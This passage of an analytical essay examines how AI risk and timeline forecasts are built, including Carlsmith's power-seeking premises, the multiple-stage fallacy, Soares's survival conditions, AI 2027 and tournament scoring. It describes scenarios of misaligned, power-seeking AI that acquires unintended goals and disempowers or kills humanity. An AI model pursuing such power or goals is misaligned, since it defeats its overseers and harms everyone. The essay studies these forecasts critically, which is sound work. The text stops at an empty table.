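The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used fewer steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wanted the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each of his probabilities also assumes that the earlier premises are true:

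- It will be possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic position: 65%.
- People will have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
- It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still seem attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, on the order of $1 trillion or more: 65%.
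- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The average probability of a premise would only have to rise from 61% to 68% to produce that change.

Carlsmith's product leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse obedient AI. His third premise also isn't strictly necessary for a catastrophe, because a careless company could release a dangerous system even if a safe one were only slightly harder to build.

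### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky tells people to feel each added detail as a burden, but he also thinks they can take this too far. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes people who break an event into stages, multiply the stages' probabilities, and cite the conjunction fallacy to justify the tiny result. He used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, lists Silver's six stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each, so his estimate for all six was at most 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By the following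 March, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August might not have been crazy, but he objects to the 25%, because a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than Silver had thought. This is a good criticism, though the comparison with the markets exaggerates the mistake. Silver's figure had to cover every way that Trump might have survived four stages, including very narrow ones, whereas traders in March knew how he had done it.

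Correcting only the last two stages doesn't fix the forecast. Using 74% instead of 25% for the two together would have raised Silver's original estimate to just 4.6%. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his later view that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six stages give 10% to 15% if they average 68% to 73%, so he must have been too pessimistic about the early stages as well.

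Multiplication may not have been the main cause of Silver's error. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he blamed himself for not basing his early forecasts on a statistical model. His team had also compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns failed (Morris, 2016). That comparison would have suggested a low probability even without multiplying the probabilities of separate stages.

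### Three ways to get too low a number

The objection combines three criticisms. One is that forecasters don't really assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know they should do it, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs much less than seeing it would.

His other example is the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman multiplied about 30 probabilities. A reader who defended Yudkowsky calculated that these numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be properly frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be better at developing ways to revive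 people, so most of the later probabilities should go up. Making that adjustment properly for 30 steps is daunting.

Forecasters may also treat optional steps as required. Arbital points out that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to survive the endgame. Leaving out a 50% stage doubles the estimate, but here that only raises it from 1.6% to 3.1%. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error played a critical role in Silver's forecast.

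The remaining criticism is that people avoid very high probabilities. Suppose someone splits an event with a true probability of 90% into 24 steps that must all succeed. A forecaster who gives every step 95% will put the event at 29%. To get 90%, the steps would have to average 99.6%, a probability few people would dare to give anything in politics or technology. Yudkowsky thinks readers of research on overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they have learned to distrust such numbers. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

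Multiplication is still valid, but the inputs can be wrong in a way that more steps will make worse. Yudkowsky goes further and advises against ever using the method. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman disagrees. He writes that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had passed a threshold he set beforehand. He thinks listing the steps is useful when there is little else to go on, because it helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects will take. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time.

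Yudkowsky's case rests on two examples, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work. A proper test would compare many forecasts, some made with steps and some without, against what happened.

### Whether the objection applies to the 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism. They write that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give low odds, but they deny having overlooked other routes or used unconditional probabilities. They say their steps don't depend on a particular kind of algorithm. They also assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and would face higher risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics but a lower risk of natural ones. So they did adjust their numbers for success at the earlier steps, and some of the adjustments lowered the odds of transformative AI.

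Sanders also told critics that the charge of overconfidence applied instead to people who expect transformative AI by 2043, because they have to be confident about many things at once. He said that his and Allyn-Feuer's product was small because they were unsure about every step. This is a good answer if every step is necessary and the steps can fail separately, but the critics doubted both.

One critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above its average, and answering "one in 32" because each number has an even chance of being above its own average. For ordinary bell-shaped distributions the right answer is one half, since a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, efficient algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a very capable AI could manage with crude robots. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because the mistake is to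 require success at every step. The critic later acknowledged that the step about running costs does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, but couldn't tell what the 60% and 40% given for the steps before it were supposed to measure.

The running-cost step depends on a guess about the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders equated a human brain with a computer doing 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought early transformative AI might need 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. The same critic put the computers in self-driving cars at about 10¹⁴. If driving takes 1% of the brain, as Sanders supposed for the sake of argument, their brain estimate suggests that it needs at least 10¹⁸. Sanders replied that an equally wide range for driving would have started at 10¹⁴, and that the cars still drove poorly in unfamiliar places. But a true value at the bottom of a range suggests that the range was too high.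 Sanders said that a brain estimate 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's 16%. Raising it to 36% would make the final answer 0.9%.

The sharpest criticisms concerned the steps about delays:

- On war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were mostly worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the step about war assumes that chip production has already grown enormously, and in that case a critic would expect Taiwan to matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism, and said they might have based their number too much on where factories are now.
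- Extensive regulation would slow the development of algorithms and chips. If both have nevertheless advanced as far as the earlier steps require, extensive regulation is less likely to have happened, so 70% may be too low.
- A depression also seems less likely in a world where AI is about to do most jobs cheaply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used a risk of about 0.5% a year.

Sanders had a better answer to the objection that Taiwan's chips were not essential. He agreed that they were not, but thought that losing TSMC would cause a delay of a few years while other companies adapted their designs and built factories. If the technology would otherwise arrive only in the last five or ten years before 2043, a delay that long might have an even chance of pushing it past the deadline.

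This answer also shows how much the order of the steps matters. A critic noted that if the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the cases where they do happen, they will probably happen just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Sanders clarified that the delays come earlier. The combined probability of the first five steps is the chance of success assuming no major disruption, and that of the last five is the chance that no disruption prevents it. This division is consistent, but it leaves out disruptions that make success more likely.

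The critic who raised the point about timing added three events that could speed up AI development: an international race to build AI, a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive superintelligent AI, and an economic boom that floods AI with money. If each has a 5% chance of letting the world meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, the chance that at least one does so is 14%, and the estimate for transformative AI rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the estimate rises to about 3%. The critic conceded that a disruption can more easily prevent a narrow success than reverse a failure that would have missed the deadline by decades. Still, Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher estimates and said it was very reasonable to include them.

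Much of the disagreement is about how much AI can speed up its own development. If AI that can do research leads quickly to better algorithms, cheaper chips and better robots, then several of the ten steps would follow from one event, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the result too low. Sanders expected a smaller effect. He estimated that OpenAI had about 400 people, and said that automating half their work would be like having 800, who would still have to wait for computers and experiments.

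### What has happened to the steps since 2023

The most direct evidence so far concerns the steps about algorithms and running costs. AI systems have become far better at programming, mathematics and other mental work, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which makes rapid growth in chips and power more likely. There is less evidence about robots.

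The evidence on learning from the real world is mixed. Sanders wrote in 2023 that he regularly rode in driverless taxis run by Cruise in San Francisco. That October, California suspended Cruise's permits after an accident, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the taxi business. Cruise's rival Waymo expanded to several more American cities. By Sanders's own standard, driverless taxis all over the United States by 2030 would fit his forecast if they were still rare elsewhere. A rapid spread to many countries would be a strong reason to raise the forecast.

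No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far, but three and a half years is a short time. If those risks and the risk of a delay caused by AI were spread evenly over 20 years, getting through the first three and a half would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38% to 45%, and the final estimate from 0.40% to 0.47%. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which slightly reduces the damage a war over Taiwan could do.

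If the steps about algorithms, learning and running costs all succeeded tomorrow, the probabilities of the other seven would still multiply to only 10%. That can't be the right estimate for a world that already had cheap AI able to learn any job, with more than 16 years left to build robots and factories. It would be the same mistake as giving Trump a 25% chance after he had passed four stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that their later probabilities assume the earlier steps succeed sometime before 2043, probably late, rather than now. In that case, a reader who learns that a step has succeeded early must re-estimate the later steps as well as changing that step's probability to 100%.

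### Five chances to avoid disaster

A dispute in 2026 tested the objection on a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who already knew about it. The blogger had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger's much lower figure of 2.6% was based on five ways humanity might escape. One is alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend.

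| Way to avoid disaster | Chance that it works | Chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog argued that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. He said his case differed from Silver's because he had assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. If Trump survived the first three stages, he would very likely survive the rest, whereas an AI that turns out to be misaligned might still fail to kill everyone.

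Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought the review made all three errors. He particularly disliked its suggestion of taking the outside view on each step. Someone could divide the next hundred years into a hundred steps and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year like 2093 that nobody knows much about. Multiplying those chances would give a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. A default number that seems harmless for one step can produce almost any answer if someone repeats it often enough.

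He also named ways AI could cause disaster that the five stages leave out. People might use obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or humanity might gradually lose its influence to AI without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the risk of misuse at 8%, so his total for AI catastrophe is well above 2.6%. The omission matters only if someone quotes 2.6% as the whole risk.

It is harder to judge whether he had assumed failure at the earlier stages. If ordinary training doesn't make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is difficult, which should lower the chance that better methods work. He gave ordinary training and better methods the same 70% chance. He may still have adjusted, if he would otherwise have trusted the better methods even more. But the estimated risk depends heavily on the adjustment. If better methods and shutting AI down each had a 40% chance of working,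 the risk would be 7.8%, three times his estimate.

### Survival as the long chain

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%. People had told him that such a disaster seemed to require an unlikely series of events. He replied that survival requires one, and that disaster happens if any part of it fails.

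His list has about 15 main conditions. Some concern the world. There must be a way to use early AI to prevent a disaster, and a leading organisation must know about it, accept it and have enough time. Others concern alignment researchers, who must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely before they have a powerful AI to study. The rest concern the organisation, which must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

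A long list of ways to fail can mislead in the same way as a long list of requirements for AI by 2043, since both are lists of things that must all go right. Soares raises this problem himself and calls it the "dual fallacy". He accepts that his conditions for survival are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Adding conditions therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of Covid tests and protective equipment as evidence.

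He gives no probabilities for the separate conditions, but an example shows how much the correlation can matter. Suppose each of 15 conditions has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 3.5%. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that humanity is very competent. If it is, each condition has a 98% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 75.5% chance. Every condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all 15 is now about 16%. Most of that comes from the case where humanity is very competent, so the result depends mainly on how likely that case is, which can't be estimated by adding more conditions to the list.

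Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary. Soares notes that very good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination, and that people might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by first learning to copy human brains into computers. A reader of his essay pointed out that his list also left out a step. Failure at any condition means ruin only if an early misaligned AI can defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is an easy standard to beat. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about three days of practice against itself. That is evidence that AI can far exceed people at a well-defined task, but taking over the world is much harder to practise than a game.

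A forecaster can check for these problems by multiplying out both the steps to disaster and the conditions for survival. The two results should add up to 100%, because one or the other must happen. If five steps to disaster give 2.6% and 15 conditions for survival give 3.5%, they add up to only about 6%.

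## AI 2027, a forecast told as a detailed story

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of steps must estimate each one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a story in which AI overtakes people at every mental task within three years. It combines a broad claim about how fast AI will improve with many details about companies, governments and the AI systems themselves. Readers have often judged the broad claim by the details, or the details by the broad claim.

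Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 in April 2025. He wrote it with the superforecaster Eli Lifland, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and Thomas Larsen, who had done research on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The work also involved about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might develop, and comments from more than 100 readers.

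The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its AI can do nearly all programming, and China steals a copy. By the end of the year AI does the research itself and far exceeds the best humans at every mental task. The company finds signs that its AI has goals nobody intended, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and the AI builds an economy run by robots and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works.

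The authors wrote the race ending first and consider it more likely. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they added the other ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending might make them seem too confident. They also tried to write an ending in which humanity slowed down long enough to be safe even if the technical problems were hard, but gave up because they couldn't make the politics believable.

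AI 2027 came with separate forecasts of computing power, security, the goals of future AI, when AI will be able to automate programming, and how fast progress will be after that. The story used the computing power forecast more or less directly, but it mostly didn't use the two forecasts about timing. Lifland said that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the project began, and that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. So the timing models explain why the team found 2027 believable, but the date did not come from them.

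### Why they included so much detail

Lifland said many people talk about AI taking over without working out how it would happen. A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with, and anyone can later check it against what happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and they compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

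They also cite an earlier success, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future published in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted that models would write out their reasoning in steps, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date might take the account for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". But the export controls came about two years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, AI learned to play the board game Diplomacy well about three years earlier, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

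This is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading, but weaker evidence for writing forecasts as stories, since it is one case that people remember because it did well. Nobody keeps a list of the scenarios from 2021 that failed. As a single conjunction, *What 2026 Looks Like* was false as soon as one detail went wrong, and its admirers are praising the share of its details that came true. It also stopped in 2026, before AI takes over AI research, so it doesn't test Kokotajlo's ability to forecast that part.

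### The most likely year and the median

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. They can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for a new technology:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
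| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year (the mode), but that there is a 75% chance the technology will arrive later. The median is 2029. The distribution is lopsided because the technology could arrive decades late but only a little early. Forecasts for AI stretch further into the future for another reason, which the AI Futures Project mentions. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers will probably slow if the technology takes a long time.

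When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, around the 80th percentile for speed, with about a one in five chance of things going even faster.

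Many readers understandably missed this, because the title contained a single year and the authors did not add a note about the medians to the front page until November 2025. One reply to *My AI predictions for 2027*, whose author looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027, pointed out that the scenario's authors all also expected things to take longer than that.

The press made the problem worse. After the group released a new model in December 2025, The Guardian and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that the newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output, which is closer to a median, and mistook output based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. With the invented forecast above, a journalist could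 report "2027" one week and "2029" the next, and announce a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

### Too many details and too few accidents

The simplest criticism is that every detail has to hold for the story to come true, and Lifland doesn't dispute it. "AI 2027" had to give the AI a specific goal, and he recalls giving the chosen goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, the complete story can't be more probable than that. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. The stolen copy, the committee vote and the biological weapon lower the probability further.

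He replies that vague forecasts are more likely to be true but less useful, and that the authors tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. That is a fair defence of writing the story, but it gives readers no reason to believe the details. A critic can't use the details to dismiss the date either, because the goals an AI ends up with have little to do with when it learns to program.

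The steps are also not independent. Lifland argues that if AI automates programming early, it probably needed less computing power than people feared, and the later steps will probably be quick too. The multiple-stage objection would apply to any estimate that multiplied the steps' probabilities without allowing for this.

Max Harms likes the scenario but thinks it is too smooth. A team that always writes down the most plausible next step will leave out tariffs, wars and scandals, because each is unlikely in any given month, and will therefore fall into the planning fallacy. Harms expects surprises to slow AI down more than they speed it up.

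Lifland agrees with much of this, and gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, probably nothing very strange will happen, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%. He thinks the scenario should perhaps have included more such events, but critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

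The main timing model had the same gap, but *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) states it openly. The model assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies.

### The timeline model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist, writing as titotal, who went through the forecasting model's code. One of the model's two methods relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the level they thought an AI would need to replace a leading company's programmers.

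They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, is then at most

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. One reader changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, and the model still gave 2026 as the most likely time for superhuman programming. If such a large change barely affects the forecast, the forecast depends little on the data. The 10% figure had a large effect, but the original model included no uncertainty about it.

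Lifland defends the general shape of the curve. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must shoot up at some point. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one. But he accepts that it is very hard to say when the curve should turn upwards, which is what the model was supposed to forecast.

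After titotal's criticism, the forecasters dropped one of their arguments for the curve and admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical output. Lifland also changed the model, but told AXRP that titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement, which put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old model had. So titotal was right that the first model could not support a precise date, though this did not show that 2027 was wrong.

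Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* questions the story's account of what happens after AI can program. In the story, AI programmers make AI research five times as fast. The reviewer expects it to become between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, because researchers already have more ideas than they have computers to test them on, and a few hundred thousand extra programmers would have to wait for the same computers. Lifland grants that the size of the effect is very uncertain, but says that a very fast feedback loop, in which better AI builds better AI, still looks plausible when he and his co-authors use their own estimates.

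### Whether the story makes readers too confident

Critics also object to the form. The critic titotal thinks the mixture of a gripping story and serious-looking research may have made *AI 2027* so popular. Inference Magazine calls it a "backwards rationalisation" and points out that turning a forecast into a plot removes much of the uncertainty. The story gives each step a single date, but Lifland's 80% range ran from two weeks to 18 months for AI programmers to gain one of the skills they would still lack, and from one month to four years for them to become cheap and fast enough.

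In its defence, AI 2027 gives ranges in its supplements, has two endings, and is presented as one of many possible futures. But Lifland told AXRP that a story makes the subject feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument does. He counts this as an advantage, while the critics worry about the same effect. Reading about an invasion of Poland presumably also made a diplomatic break feel more real to the forecasters in Istanbul.

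Nobody seems to have measured how *AI 2027* affected its readers' probability estimates. Lifland has the impression that many people came to see that AI could advance quickly, which pleases him, but he is unhappy that some seem to have fixated on the exact year. A researcher could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to read the full story, a dry summary of the same arguments, or nothing, and then asking them all how likely superhuman AI is by the end of 2027. If the story raised estimates more than the summary did, the difference would be due to the story format.

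### How the authors' dates moved

For most of a year the authors' forecasts got later. The table gives their medians for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Their forecasts then reversed direction. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and announced that their dates would from then on assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of them had assumed this before, so the older dates are not strictly comparable.

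The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

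Their main reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Less than three months earlier, the probability of AI speeding up progress that much by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model. They then tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods start from the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and nearly all of them will be wrong if the acceleration turns out to be temporary.

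Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction but a little too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says people should have been changing their minds months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's evidence is about AI doing AI research, while the AGI forecast also requires that research to produce AI that beats experts at everything else.

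Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that AGI arrives before 2028. If AGI requires the researcher first, these estimates imply an 83% chance that AGI follows by the end of 2027, given that the researcher arrives that year. Faster research at Anthropic supports the 60% but gives much less support to the 83%, especially for anyone who thinks, as many sceptics do, that the obstacle to AGI will be collecting data from other kinds of work.

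### Which predictions came true

The scenario's early chapters were specific enough to grade. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside review, put progress about one month behind the predictions for mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, was less favorable. It found that the measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the others were on schedule.

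Some of the results were:

- On a test of fixing real software problems, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the story the leading company got there in June.
- They had expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months. They now think the lead was two months at most.

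The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. When they counted every prediction equally, the median was 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. A comment on the website Second Thoughts explains that the figure for how much AI speeds up research was very low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting level.

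By August 2026 they put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the story's. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had not, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. Their worst miss was on public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI, though they suspected it was a bad measure. In November they judged that the speed-up from AI doing AI research was five months ahead of the story.

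The details have a mixed record, but the claim that AI would soon automate programming and start to speed up its own development looks right. The errors about China and the survey hardly affect that claim. The error about the lead matters more, but it affects the scenario's endings rather than its forecast of how fast AI develops. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can pause for a few months because it is ahead. A company with a lead of a few weeks would be overtaken if it did the same.

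The scenario's boldest prediction is that AI will go from automating programming to far exceeding every human expert in about a year. This happens during 2027 in the story, so the gradings so far don't test it.

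## How forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

Many famous twentieth-century predictions about AI were too optimistic, as we would expect if forecasters tend to find good stories too convincing. Since 2022, however, most of the forecasters whom researchers have scored expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Neither record directly tests the conjunction effect, because nearly all these forecasts were single dates or test scores, not stories. But a reader who had responded to the effect by lowering every forecast of AI progress since 2022 would have made most of them less accurate.

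### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

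The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best answers, so for questions about years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted those answers best got the highest score. This gives people a reason to consider what other careful forecasters would conclude, but it can't penalise a mistake that everyone makes.

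Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

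The two groups had four months to discuss their differences and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much.

Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This is a reason to trust the low estimates only if reciprocal scores reflect insight into AI. They may not, because superforecasters scored higher than experts only by being better at predicting each other's forecasts, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

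In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something that changes the world as much. With that assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. One person could consistently give both of the superforecasters' figures only if they put the chance of such AI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, since 22.5% × 1% is already 0.225%. Group medians don't have to be consistent in this way, but the superforecasters' low estimate seems to have come partly from doubt that the technology would arrive in time.

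### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
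| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 according to the experts'. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, and someone who underestimated that would get every question wrong. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

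By contrast, the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

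Experts on AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament therefore doesn't support a general rule for adjusting technological forecasts toward faster or slower change.

### The 18 months to October 2026

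Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his and others' forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too cautious. He found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected too much, and only by a little. What they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

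Many of Todd's comparisons come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
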